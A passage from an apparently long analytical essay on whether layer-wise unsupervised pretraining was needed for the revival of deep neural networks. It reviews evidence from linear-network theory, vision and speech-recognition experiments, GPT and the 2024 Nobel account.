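where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow while *u* is small, which produces a plateau, and then speeds up. The strength of a mode is the product of its strengths in all the layers, so small weights cause much longer plateaus in deeper networks. The table applies Saxe and colleagues' formulas to a mode with target strength 1 that must reach 0.999. The learning rate shrinks with depth to keep training stable, and the units of time are arbitrary.

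| Starting strength of the mode | Time with one hidden layer | Time with infinitely many layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13.8 | about 1,013 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

If the mode starts reasonably strong, even infinite depth costs almost nothing. (This counts updates, each of which takes more computation in a deeper network.)

Saxe and colleagues showed that pretraining with linear autoencoders can provide such a start. Each layer learns to pass on the principal components of the inputs at nearly full strength, without mixing them. This helps the final task only if the patterns that matter for predicting the labels line up with those components, which Saxe and colleagues found to be approximately true for MNIST. The condition resembles the requirement that learning about the inputs should help predict the labels, but it determines how fast the network learns, not how well it generalises.

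They then trained linear networks of up to 100 layers, counting input and output, on MNIST. They chose the best of 20 learning rates for each depth and counted the updates needed to reach a fixed training error. Learning time grew with depth when the networks started from random weights scaled to preserve the average size of signals, but not when they were pretrained.

Random orthogonal weights worked just as well without pretraining. An orthogonal matrix satisfies *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*, so it can rotate or reflect a signal but never changes its length. Independent random weights preserve length only on average. Suppose, as a simplification, that every layer multiplies the squared length of a signal by 1.5 in one direction and by 0.5 in another. The average factor is 1, but after 20 layers the squared length has grown about 3,300-fold in the first direction and shrunk to about a millionth in the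 second. Real random matrices stretch different directions at each layer, but their product still amplifies a few directions and suppresses almost all the others, so most of the error signal is lost even though its average size stays the same.

The redrawn-weights test also could not detect any benefit from a near-orthogonal arrangement of the pretrained weights, because drawing each weight independently would destroy that arrangement. That benefit should be small, though, in networks with only one or two hidden layers. Saxe and colleagues found only a modest difference at depths of around six and expected it to grow in deeper networks.

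The theory does not fully carry over to nonlinear networks, as they acknowledged. In 100-layer tanh networks with orthogonal weights at the right scale, vectors in a substantial share of directions kept roughly their original length, but this was measured at initialisation and did not test training. They also showed that a pretrained five-layer linear network learned MNIST faster than a randomly initialised one, even counting pretraining time, but the baseline was weak. Its random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so with 200 units per layer, each layer multiplied the signal's squared length by 200 × 0.01² = 0.02 on average.

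### The advantages that remained

Saxe and colleagues also reviewed what pretraining still contributed once researchers had better starting weights and optimisers. In the studies they surveyed, pretrained networks consistently learned faster than carefully initialised random ones, with both Hessian-free optimisation and stochastic gradient descent. Given enough time, second-order methods and good scaling could bring both kinds of network to the same final training error, so the remaining optimisation advantage of pretraining was speed.

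Pretraining also still improved generalisation in some cases, including Martens's digit autoencoders. Linear networks could not explain this advantage, because they all reach the same solution with enough training, and Saxe and colleagues left it outside their theory. They thought it was still unclear whether pretraining would help when combined with momentum, convolutional networks, large labelled datasets or dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off units during training.

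## Pretraining when labels are few or plentiful

Once researchers could train deep networks from random initialisation, they needed another reason to use pretraining. If the Toronto group was right that labels carry too little information, pretraining should help most when unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones, and less as labels accumulate. If pretraining only speeds up training, a randomly initialised network should catch up after enough updates, however few labels it has.

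The prediction is that pretraining helps more when unlabelled images outnumber labelled ones. The earlier MNIST results do not test this, because both stages of training used the same images. Pretraining still lowered test error, so it does not need extra unlabelled data to help.

### Rectified units with more and fewer labels

Glorot and colleagues pretrained networks with denoising autoencoders on all 233,172 training images from a version of NORB, a dataset of toy photographs, and fine-tuned them on labelled subsets of increasing size. Pretraining improved networks with tanh units at every size. It helped networks with rectified units a lot when labels were few, but the gain shrank as the labelled set grew and disappeared when every image had a label. The prediction implies this pattern if rectified units had already removed the optimisation problem. The gain that tanh networks kept may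 then reflect poor optimisation, though we cannot confirm that from test errors alone.

They also compared the two kinds of unit on four fully labelled datasets. Each cell in the table gives the test error without pretraining, then with it.

| Dataset | Training images | Tanh units | Rectified units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 1.57%, 1.16% | 1.43%, 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 52.62%, 50.79% | 50.86%, 49.96% |
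| NORB | 233,172 | 19.29%, 17.66% | 16.40%, 16.46% |
| Distorted characters | 81.9 million | 36.46%, 35.89% | 32.64%, 32.86% |

With rectified units, pretraining helped slightly on the two smaller datasets and not at all on the two larger ones. The ratio of unlabelled to labelled images was the same for all four, so the number of labels seems to matter independently of that ratio.

Their text experiment used 10,000 labelled restaurant reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones to train networks to predict a rating from one to five stars. A pretrained network with three hidden layers had a root-mean-square error of 0.746 stars, while the same network without pretraining never did better than 0.833. A pretrained network with one hidden layer scored 0.807, so the extra layers also helped.

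Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, tested whether pretraining still helped convolutional networks with rectified units. They pretrained three convolutional layers greedily as an autoencoder. They trained each new layer to help reconstruct the original image, rather than the output of the layer below as in the 2006 method. Pretraining used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and fine-tuning used between 100 and 5,000 labelled images per class. The table shows test accuracy for networks that also trained on slightly shifted copies of the images.

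| Unlabelled to labelled | Labels per class | Random initialisation | Pretrained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:1 | 100 | 47.01% | 55.45% | 8.44 |
| 10:1 | 500 | 64.76% | 68.42% | 3.66 |
| 5:1 | 1,000 | 73.30% | 74.06% | 0.76 |
| 1:1 | 5,000 | 82.73% | 83.64% | 0.91 |

An earlier tanh network by Masci and colleagues had gained only 3.22 points from pretraining at a 50:1 ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples. Rectified units therefore did not make pretraining redundant when labels were scarce.

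In a second set of runs, without the shifted copies, pretraining raised accuracy by 4.09 points at 50:1 but lowered it by 0.67 points at 1:1. Paine and colleagues concluded that pretraining hurts when the ratio is low, but the evidence for harm is weak. The drop is 67 of 10,000 test images, only a little more than one standard error if the two networks' mistakes were independent, and the runs with shifted copies showed a gain of similar size at the same ratio. A safer conclusion is that pretraining made no clear difference once every image had a label.

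Both studies changed the ratio by removing labels from a fixed set of images, so they cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the number of labels. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) varied the two separately, using small models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. With only 10,000 labelled jets for fine-tuning, increasing the pretraining set from 100,000 to 100 million jets made essentially no difference for most of the seven pretraining set-ups, some of which used labels. With the full labelled set, more pretraining data helped nearly all of them. So a higher ratio does not by itself bring a larger gain, at least in models of this size.

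### Dropout and altered copies

Two other techniques reduce overfitting when labels are scarce, and they need neither unlabelled data nor a separate training stage. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced one of them, dropout. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout omits each hidden unit with probability ½. Training therefore favours features that are useful in many combinations over features that help only when particular other units correct their errors. At test time all the units are active, with their outgoing weights halved so that the next layer receives about the same total input as in training. Omitting different sets of units from a network with N hidden units can produce 2ᴺ networks, which all share the same weights, and the full network approximates the average of their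 predictions.

The other technique, data augmentation, makes new labelled examples by altering old ones in ways that leave the label unchanged, such as shifting a photograph or flipping it left to right. A pretrained network must learn from the data how images vary, while augmentation supplies some of that knowledge directly. Augmentation requires someone to know which changes preserve the label, since flipping a picture of a truck is harmless but flipping a "b" turns it into a "d".

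Hinton and colleagues tested dropout on permutation-invariant MNIST, with and without pretraining. The table gives the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images. (A deep Boltzmann machine is a relative of the deep belief network with undirected connections between all its layers.)

| Starting weights | Ordinary backpropagation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 160 | about 110 |
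| Deep belief network | 118 | 92 |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | about 94 | 79 |

Dropout without pretraining did about as well as a pretrained deep belief network without dropout. When both networks used dropout, the pretrained network's lead over random initialisation fell from 42 mistakes to about 18. Dropout could therefore provide more than half of pretraining's benefit with less effort, though the comparison is rough because the networks differed in size and training.

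Omitting units at random does not make the training set easier to fit, so this overlap suggests that much of pretraining's benefit on MNIST was regularisation. The recipe also changed optimisation. Hinton and colleagues capped the size of each unit's incoming weights, which let them start with a very high learning rate and, in their view, search the space of weights far more thoroughly. For pretrained networks, they removed the cap and kept the learning rate low to avoid losing the features pretraining had found.

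Pinchaud (2012), in *Unsupervised pre-training helps to conserve views from input distribution*, suggests one reason for the overlap. On a version of MNIST where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, pretrained features preserved several separate clues to the label, while supervised training discarded most of them. Dropout also favours several clues, since any one may be missing.

With very few labels, the three techniques together raised accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. In Paine and colleagues' runs at 50:1, pretraining alone added 4.09 points, augmentation 2.67 and dropout 0.59, for a sum of 7.35, while all three together added 15.86. With all 50,000 labels, dropout and augmentation reached 86.70% accuracy without pretraining and 86.44% with it.

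They found a similar pattern on STL-10, a dataset with 100,000 unlabelled photographs, when they trained on 1,000 labelled ones at a time. Pretraining raised accuracy from 62.01% to 65.88% in networks that used dropout and simple augmentation. When they also randomly changed the colours of the labelled photographs, accuracy reached 68.51% without pretraining, and pretraining added only 1.69 points. The colour changes therefore removed over half of the gain from pretraining, even with 100 unlabelled photographs for every labelled one.

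Pretraining could still help somewhat when the training data were heavily augmented. A University of Toronto tutorial slide lists test errors for Ranzato and colleagues' convolutional networks when they were also trained on 600,000 distorted digits. The error was 0.49% with backpropagation alone and 0.39% with layer-wise pretraining, a difference of ten test images.

### When unlabelled data provably saves labels

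Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, proved that, under certain conditions, unlabelled examples reduce the number of labels needed. They assume that an input *x* and its label *y* are connected only through a hidden representation *z*, so that once *z* is known, *x* gives no further information about *y*. They first fit a model of *x* and *z* to *m* unlabelled examples by maximum likelihood, then freeze that model and fit a predictor of *y* to *n* labelled examples.

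Their main result limits the excess risk, which is how much worse the learned predictor does on new data than the best possible one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are

√(C₁/*m*) + √(C₂/*n*) with pretraining, and √(C₁₂/*n*) with labels alone

where C₁ measures the complexity of the models of *x* and *z*, C₂ that of the predictors built on *z*, and C₁₂ that of the two combined. Pretraining moves the cost of learning the representation from the labelled examples to the unlabelled ones. It pays when unlabelled examples are plentiful and predicting *y* from *z* is much simpler than predicting it from *x*.

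A linear example shows how pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose *r* hidden factors produce both the *d* components of each input and its label. With *m* unlabelled and *n* labelled examples, the excess risk scales as *d*/*m* + *r*/*n* with pretraining and as *d*/*n* for ordinary regression. If *d* = 1,000, *r* = 10, *m* = 1,000,000 and *n* = 1,000, then, ignoring constants, the risk is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 with pretraining and 1 with regression. Regression would need about 91,000 labels to reach 0.011. If *m* = *n*, however, the expression for pretraining is no smaller than the one for regression.

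The result depends on what Ge and colleagues call an informative condition. Learning the distribution of *x* accurately must also reveal how *x* relates to *z*, except for differences that the second stage can undo, such as the numbering of clusters. Their counterexample sets *z* = *Ax*, where the components of *x* are independent and normally distributed. The inputs have the same distribution whatever the matrix *A* is, so even unlimited unlabelled data says nothing about *A*. (The sine example of the Montréal group fails for the same reason.)

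This theory covers only generalisation. It assumes that the first stage finds the best-fitting model, so it ignores any difficulty in training, and it omits fine-tuning. It therefore cannot explain why pretraining helped on MNIST with no surplus of unlabelled images, although its upper bound on the risk does not rule out such a benefit. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) studies frozen features in a related mathematical model. Pretraining had the clearest advantage over ordinary regression when unlabelled data were plentiful and labels were scarce. Over a broad range of sample sizes, an extra unlabelled example reduced the error more than an extra labelled one.

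### Pretraining all the layers together

Later pretraining kept the two stages of the 2006 method but gave up training one layer at a time. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, described the first of OpenAI's GPT models, and cited Erhan and colleagues' finding that pretraining acts as a regulariser. Their network was a Transformer with 12 layers. It learned from more than 7,000 unpublished books to predict each token *uᵢ* (a word or part of one) from the *k* tokens before it, by maximising

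Σᵢ log P(*uᵢ* | *uᵢ*₋ₖ, …, *uᵢ*₋₁)

This single objective trained all the layers at once. For each task, Radford and colleagues then added an output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled examples, usually for three passes over them.

The 2006 method pretrained one layer at a time, so error signals did not have to cross many layers until fine-tuning. In GPT, they had to cross all 12 layers from the first update. This kind of pretraining works only if deep networks can already be trained from random weights, so it cannot be what made them trainable. The 2006 groups mostly pretrained on the images they later classified, while GPT learned from books and then moved to tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

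Pretraining raised the average score on eight language tasks from 59.9 to 74.7, but the gains did not depend only on the number of labels. On a sentence-similarity task with about 5,700 training examples, the score rose from 30.9 to 82.0. On RTE, which has 2,490 examples and asks whether one sentence follows from another, it rose only from 53.8 to 56.0, where guessing would score about 50. RTE may have had too few labels for the network to use what it had learned in pretraining. Radford and colleagues also tried continuing to predict tokens during fine-tuning, which seemed to help on larger datasets but not on smaller ones. The average was slightly higher without it, at 75.0.

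### Faster training or better accuracy

Computer vision researchers commonly pretrained networks on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, then fine-tuned them for other tasks. This pretraining is supervised, but it raises the same question. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) studied it on COCO, a dataset of photographs for locating and identifying objects. To let a standard system learn from random initialisation, they made only two changes, using normalisation layers suited to small batches and training for longer.

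After 180,000 updates, the pretrained network had an average precision of 40.3 out of 100, compared with 36.8 for the randomly initialised one. After 540,000 updates, they were level. The table shows each network's final or best score for different amounts of labelled data.

| COCO training images | Pretrained | Random initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
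| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 images or more, pretraining saved time but did not improve the result. With 10,000 images, the pretrained network needed 60,000 updates, while the network without pretraining needed 220,000. However, Kaiming He and colleagues point out that pretraining takes about as much computation as it saves.

With 1,000 images, the randomly initialised network eventually reached the same training loss but did far worse on new images, as the generalisation explanation predicts. Tuning its settings separately raised its score only to 5.4. The same pretrained weights made training faster at every dataset size but improved generalisation only when labels were scarce. The threshold depends on more than the number of images. On PASCAL VOC, another object-detection dataset, pretraining still led by 82.7 to 77.6 with 15,000 images,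 perhaps because each image contained fewer labelled objects.

Extra images can improve a model even when pretraining on them does not. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020) compared pretraining on ImageNet with self-training, in which a trained model labels new images and another model learns from those labels. With strong augmentation, pretraining lowered an object detector's average precision by 1.0 point, while self-training on the same images raised it by more than 1.3 points.

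Recent studies in other fields only partly support the prediction that pretraining matters less as labels accumulate. *AraSSM* (2026) reports that pretraining an Arabic language model added about 1 point on a sentiment task with 94,000 labelled examples, but 34 and 51 points on the two tasks with the fewest. It also added 20 points on a task about how two sentences are related, so task difficulty mattered too. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) reports that, where pretraining helped, its lead stayed essentially the same as the labelled set grew, although the researchers had expected training from scratch to catch up.

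In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models of electrical activity in the brain with models of the same architecture trained from scratch. Pretraining improved both early progress and final performance. The gains became larger and more consistent with more labels, which is the opposite of the prediction.

These results could be consistent if the gain from pretraining first rises with the number of labels, because fine-tuning needs some labels to make use of pretrained features, and then falls. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) reports such a peak for satellite radar images. The gain was largest with 5–10% of the labels on three of four tasks, and with 1% (30 images) on the fourth. The brain-activity results would then come from the range where the gain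 is still rising, but nobody has shown this.

Some studies tested whether longer training could replace pretraining. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), a model trained from scratch reached a similar loss on real text to one pretrained on the output of random computations, but about a million examples later. *Good Enough?* (2025) found that longer training could not replace pretraining for models that outline organs in medical scans. Doubling the training of the model that started from scratch, to match pretraining and fine-tuning combined, brought no improvement, so faster training cannot explain why the pretrained models did better.

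Optimisation can also become the obstacle again when the architecture changes. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers to fill in hidden parts of their training examples before learning those examples' labels. Without extra data, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each image fed in as a sequence of pixels, from 50% to 72%. Training accuracy also rose substantially, which suggests better optimisation. Ten passes of pretraining gave much of the benefit, so the extra training time does not explain it.

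Coser and colleagues traced the problem to attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each position in a sequence take a weighted average of the others. The query and key matrices determine the weights. In a one-layer network, copying only these two matrices from the pretrained network raised accuracy from 48.6% to 60.7%, as much as copying everything. Copying everything except these two gave 50.2%.

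At the start of training, every position attends almost equally to every other, and the classifier sees only the average of all the positions' outputs. If each position begins to attend more to its neighbours while every position still receives the same total attention, the individual outputs change but their average does not, so the gradient from the labels is zero in that direction. Training the network to fill in hidden parts of the input does provide a gradient, because the objective compares each position's output with the original. Coser and colleagues proved this for a simplified layer whose attention does not depend on the input. Unlike a vanishing gradient, this obstacle can block learning even in a network with one layer.

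## What the 2006 papers contributed to the revival of neural networks

Pretraining could have revived deep networks without being technically necessary. The revival only required researchers to believe that deep networks were worth training, and a method they later abandoned could have persuaded them. The best measurements of whether pretraining was necessary come from speech recognition, where several groups trained networks with and without it. The evidence on what changed researchers' minds comes mostly from people who took part in the revival.

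### The standing of deep networks in 2006

The Nobel Committee for Physics writes in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) that training dense multilayered networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, seemed out of reach to many researchers. Hinton, who shared that prize, recalled a more pessimistic mood in his Nobel lecture, saying the prevailing view was that deep networks would never work (*Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*, 2024).

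The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation in 2004, with Hinton as its director. Bengio and LeCun were also members, so it linked the Toronto, Montréal and New York laboratories that published on layer-wise training in 2006. In a 2015 review, *Deep Learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that researchers brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep feedforward networks around 2006. They were describing their own group, but speech researchers who had no part in the 2006 papers later gave a similar account.

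*New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that neural networks were popular in speech recognition in the late 1980s and early 1990s but could not significantly outperform the standard method, which combined two models. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, several for each speech sound, and gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, estimates how well each short frame of sound fits each state.

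A neural network can replace the GMM, but it outputs the probability of a state given the sound, and the HMM needs the reverse. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) · P(sound) / P(state)

P(sound) is the same for every state, so the system can ignore it and divide each output by the state's frequency in the training data. Suppose a network gives two states probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and they make up 6% and 2% of all frames. Their scores are 5 and 10, so the second state fits the sound better.

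### A small gain on a small dataset

Two of Hinton's students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, presented a pretrained network for recognising phones in the TIMIT recordings at a workshop in 2009. It had up to eight hidden layers with a few thousand units each. Deng and colleagues recall that it was only slightly better than the best existing single system, a generative model of how speech sounds change over time. But researchers at Microsoft found that the two systems made very different errors, which encouraged them to study deep networks further.

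Later TIMIT experiments included a deep network without pretraining. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM collected the results in an overview, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*.

| System | Phone error |
|---|---|
| Combination of several kinds of classifier | 24.4% |
| Deep network, six layers, random initialisation | 23.4% |
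| Deep network, six layers, pretrained | 22.4% |
| GMM with states that depend on neighbouring phones | 21.7% |
| Deep network, eight layers, pretrained, filter-bank input | 20.7% |

Pretraining reduced the error by 1 point. Switching to filter-bank input, which describes the sound by its energy in different frequency bands, reduced it by another 1.7 points. The randomly initialised network was already competitive, but even the pretrained network did worse than the best GMM on the original input.

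The test set has only 192 sentences, or roughly 7,200 phones, so a 1-point difference could be partly due to chance. If the two networks' errors were independent, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors. However, Hinton and colleagues also report that pretraining improved every TIMIT network with more than one hidden layer, on both the development and test sets, so the effect is probably real.

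### Larger vocabularies

The next step was to recognise whole sentences. In *Context-Dependent Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Deng, Acero and colleagues changed the network's targets to states that depend on the neighbouring phones, because an "a" sounds different after "b" than after "s". On 24 hours of spoken queries to Microsoft's Bing search service, a network with five pretrained layers and 761 such states got 69.6% of sentences right, compared with 63.8% for a strong GMM system.

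Yu, Deng and Dahl (2010), in *Roles of Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, examined pretraining and fine-tuning separately by extending the training data from 24 to 48 hours. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 69.8% when they used the extra speech only for pretraining, but to 71.7% when they used the same amount of extra speech with labels for fine-tuning. At this scale, adding labelled speech improved accuracy far more than adding unlabelled speech. However, the experiment only measured the effect of extra pretraining data, so some pretraining might still have been much better than none.

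The result that drew the most attention came from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reduced the word error rate by a third, from 27.4% with a well-tuned GMM system to 18.5%. They trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units on 309 hours of speech.

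In a second 2011 paper, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues broke the improvement down into steps. The table gives word error rates on a different test set, where all the systems did somewhat better.

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| GMM | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame of input | 26.0% |
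| The same, with five more frames on each side | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers, pretrained | 17.1% |
| The same, with frame labels recomputed by the network | 16.4% |
| The same, with about two thirds of the weights set to zero | 16.1% |

Using seven hidden layers instead of one reduced the error by 5.3 points, with the number of weights held at about 45 million. Widening a single layer to about 16,000 units still left the error at 22.1%. The seven-layer network had an error of about 17.4% without pretraining, only 0.3 points higher than with it. Pretraining therefore accounts for about a twentieth of the 6.5-point difference in error between the GMM and the pretrained seven-layer network.

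### The gap shrank as networks got deeper

With a single hidden layer, pretraining made little difference on Switchboard. With two or three, networks without it did nearly 2 points worse, and the gap then narrowed steadily to 0.3 points at seven layers. (Hinton and colleagues put the benefit on this task at less than 1 point, which fits the seven-layer network but not the shallower ones.)

If pretraining helped mainly by making deep networks trainable, its advantage should have grown with depth, as it did in Erhan and colleagues' MNIST experiments. On Switchboard, however, networks without pretraining kept improving up to seven layers. The large training set and the use of momentum may explain why the results differed, but nobody isolated the cause.

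Seide and colleagues blamed pretraining itself. Contrastive divergence and passing each layer's average response up to the next RBM are both approximations, so errors could accumulate with every added layer. They tested an alternative that used labels. They trained a network with one hidden layer, replaced the output layer with a new hidden layer and a new output layer, trained the whole network again, and repeated the process. With a single pass through the data at each stage and a high learning rate, this gave a better starting point than RBMs and lowered the seven-layer network's error by another 0.3 points.

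Supervised pretraining had done much worse than RBMs on MNIST, but on Switchboard, the task that did most to establish deep networks in speech recognition, it produced the best starting weights without RBMs or unsupervised learning. Several differences may explain this. The Montréal version froze the lower layers, whereas Seide and colleagues kept adjusting them. They also stopped after one pass, which left the features less specialised to the temporary output layer. Switchboard also had far more labels than MNIST.

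### Did more labelled speech make pretraining less useful?

The Toronto group's argument about the information in labels implies that pretraining should help only a little on Switchboard. A label that picks one of 9,304 states carries at most 13.2 bits. At the usual 100 frames a second, 309 hours contain about 111 million frames, so the labels supply at most 1.5 billion bits, or about 33 per weight. The real figure is much lower, because neighbouring frames usually share a state. But even a tenth of 33 bits would be more than 25 times the 0.12 bits per weight in the Toronto digit network.

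The measurements fit this prediction. The benefit was 1 point on TIMIT, which has only a few hours of speech, and 0.3 points on Switchboard in networks of similar depth. On Aurora2, another small task, pretraining reduced word errors by more than a third in fairly clean speech but had almost no effect in very noisy speech. However, these tasks also differ in vocabulary, targets and error measure. A proper test would train the same network with and without pretraining on increasing amounts of the same speech, and none of these experiments did so. Hinton and colleagues forecast that pretraining would help far more in languages with little labelled speech.

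By 2012, deep networks had beaten GMMs trained on the same data or more in five large-vocabulary tasks.

| Task | Hours of training speech | GMM error | Deep network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |

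All five deep networks were pretrained, but the overview gave a figure for what pretraining added only for Switchboard. It attributed most of the improvement to using neighbouring frames and predicting context-dependent states. Pretraining reduced overfitting and shortened fine-tuning, but well-scaled random weights could shorten it by a similar amount with less effort. A year later, Deng and colleagues went further, writing that with plenty of labelled data, pretraining mainly served to give the weights roughly the right scale.

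Both overviews nonetheless credit pretraining with starting the change. Hinton and colleagues attribute the "resurgence of interest" in deep networks for speech to its successes, and Deng and colleagues say that it triggered the initial breakthrough. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, said the same while the change was happening. The three papers are not independent, since Hinton co-wrote both overviews and Jaitly worked in Toronto. But the co-authors from Microsoft, Google and IBM were explaining why their own field had changed direction, and had little reason to exaggerate the role of a method they were already calling dispensable.

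Deng and colleagues also explain why pretraining mattered so much even though it was dispensable. Training was so slow, even on graphics processors, that nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts of the recipe made it succeed. At first, any reasonable way of training deep networks that beat Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) would have been enough, and pretraining was the first one found.

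### ImageNet in 2012

The result that persuaded most computer vision researchers involved no unsupervised pretraining. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with eight layers of weights on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right category was missing from their entry's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images (the top-five error), compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

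The Toronto group won the 2012 ImageNet competition without unsupervised pretraining. They wrote that they had left it out to simplify their experiments, "even though we expect that it will help", especially if they could make the network much larger without getting more labelled images.

The labels in this experiment supplied little information relative to the network's size. Each label carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million of them supply about 12 million bits for 60 million weights, or 0.2 bits per weight. That is close to the figure for the 2006 digit network, and Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that it was too little to prevent considerable overfitting. To reduce the overfitting, they altered the training images and used dropout. Rectified units and two graphics processors made training fast enough to finish in five to six days.

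The winning entry did include some *supervised* pretraining. Five networks trained only on the competition images had a combined error of 16.4%. The entry reached 15.3% by adding two networks that had first learned to classify about 15 million labelled ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories. Even without those two, it would have won by almost 10 percentage points.

The 2006 papers are therefore linked to the 2012 ImageNet result more by the people involved than by method. Krizhevsky had trained deep autoencoders with RBMs in Hinton's laboratory, and Hinton co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the ImageNet paper. Without the earlier success, fewer people there would plausibly have been working on deep networks in 2012, but this cannot be measured.

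### The Nobel account

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for discoveries that enable machine learning with neural networks. The Nobel Committee for Physics features pretraining prominently in its account. It calls Hinton a leading figure in the breakthrough of the 2000s and the RBM an important tool. It describes the deep, dense networks produced by pretraining as "a milestone toward what is now known as deep learning", but also says that other methods later replaced RBM pretraining and achieved the same performance.

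The Committee limits this claim to dense networks, and credits convolutional networks and LSTM with successful applications in the 1990s. Both points match the technical record well. The Committee is less generous to the Montréal researchers. It mentions Bengio for his work on convolutional networks, but cites the 2006 paper that compared pretraining methods on MNIST only as a numbered reference in a sentence about autoencoders.

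In his lecture slides *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) made the more modest claim that pretraining with RBMs made deep learning work better between 2006 and 2011 and "helped unleash the deep learning revolution". He compared stacked RBMs to an enzyme because they helped researchers make the transition to deep learning and were no longer needed afterwards. An enzyme speeds up a reaction without changing its final equilibrium, so the comparison, taken literally, means that pretraining made deep learning arrive sooner but did not determine what it became.

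3:16 AM's 2025 essay *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* argues that Boltzmann machines play no real role in large language models or other current AI. This is largely right about today's systems, and Hinton's slides also state that researchers no longer use stacks of RBMs. But RBMs may still have helped to bring those systems about. The wider idea of learning from unlabelled data before fine-tuning outlived the RBM, and GPT used it.

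### Who was first

Schmidhuber disputes the credit. In *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism* (2024), he accuses the two laureates of republishing earlier methods without citing the people who developed them. He points to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained deep networks layer by layer in Ukraine from 1965, and to Shun-ichi Amari's work on recurrent networks in Japan. He also cites his own stack of recurrent networks from 1991 as an earlier example of unsupervised pretraining.

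The dates support him. The Committee's paper cites Amari, along with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM, but its account of layer-by-layer pretraining begins with Hinton, Osindero and Teh. The dates alone cannot establish the charge of plagiarism, which also depends on what the laureates knew and chose to leave out.

Who had the idea first is a separate question from what caused the revival. Schmidhuber's 1991 system showed that unsupervised pretraining could solve tasks that ordinary training could not, but it did not bring many researchers back to deep networks in the following fifteen years. The 2006 papers applied the idea to plain feedforward networks, tested it on a well-known benchmark, and came from laboratories already linked by a common programme. Computers were also far faster by then. Any of these differences could explain why the idea spread in 2006 and not in 1991.

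### Whether data and faster hardware would have been enough

Schmidhuber's group also supplied some of the best evidence that pretraining was unnecessary. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues reached record accuracy on MNIST with plain networks trained without pretraining, using a graphics processor and distorted images. The group's convolutional networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, a year before the ImageNet result. The Switchboard and ImageNet results support the same conclusion.

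Training depended much more on fast hardware than on pretraining. The Switchboard network took about 30 days to train on one or two graphics processors. Hinton and colleagues estimate that such processors make training 10 to 100 times faster, so the same run on ordinary processors would have taken between ten months and eight years. Pretraining reduced the error by 0.3 points and saved some time in fine-tuning, but no comparable figure exists for its speedup.

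Deep networks would very likely have succeeded eventually without the 2006 papers. It is uncertain how much later, because the people who made pretraining unnecessary had often come to deep networks through it. Glorot and Bengio worked in the group that had pretrained networks with autoencoders, and they studied random initialisation to find out why it did worse. Seide and colleagues started from a pretrained network and then looked for something better. Cireşan and colleagues are the clearest exception, because their group had worked on deep learning since the early 1990s. Their results suggest that the delay might have been only a few years.
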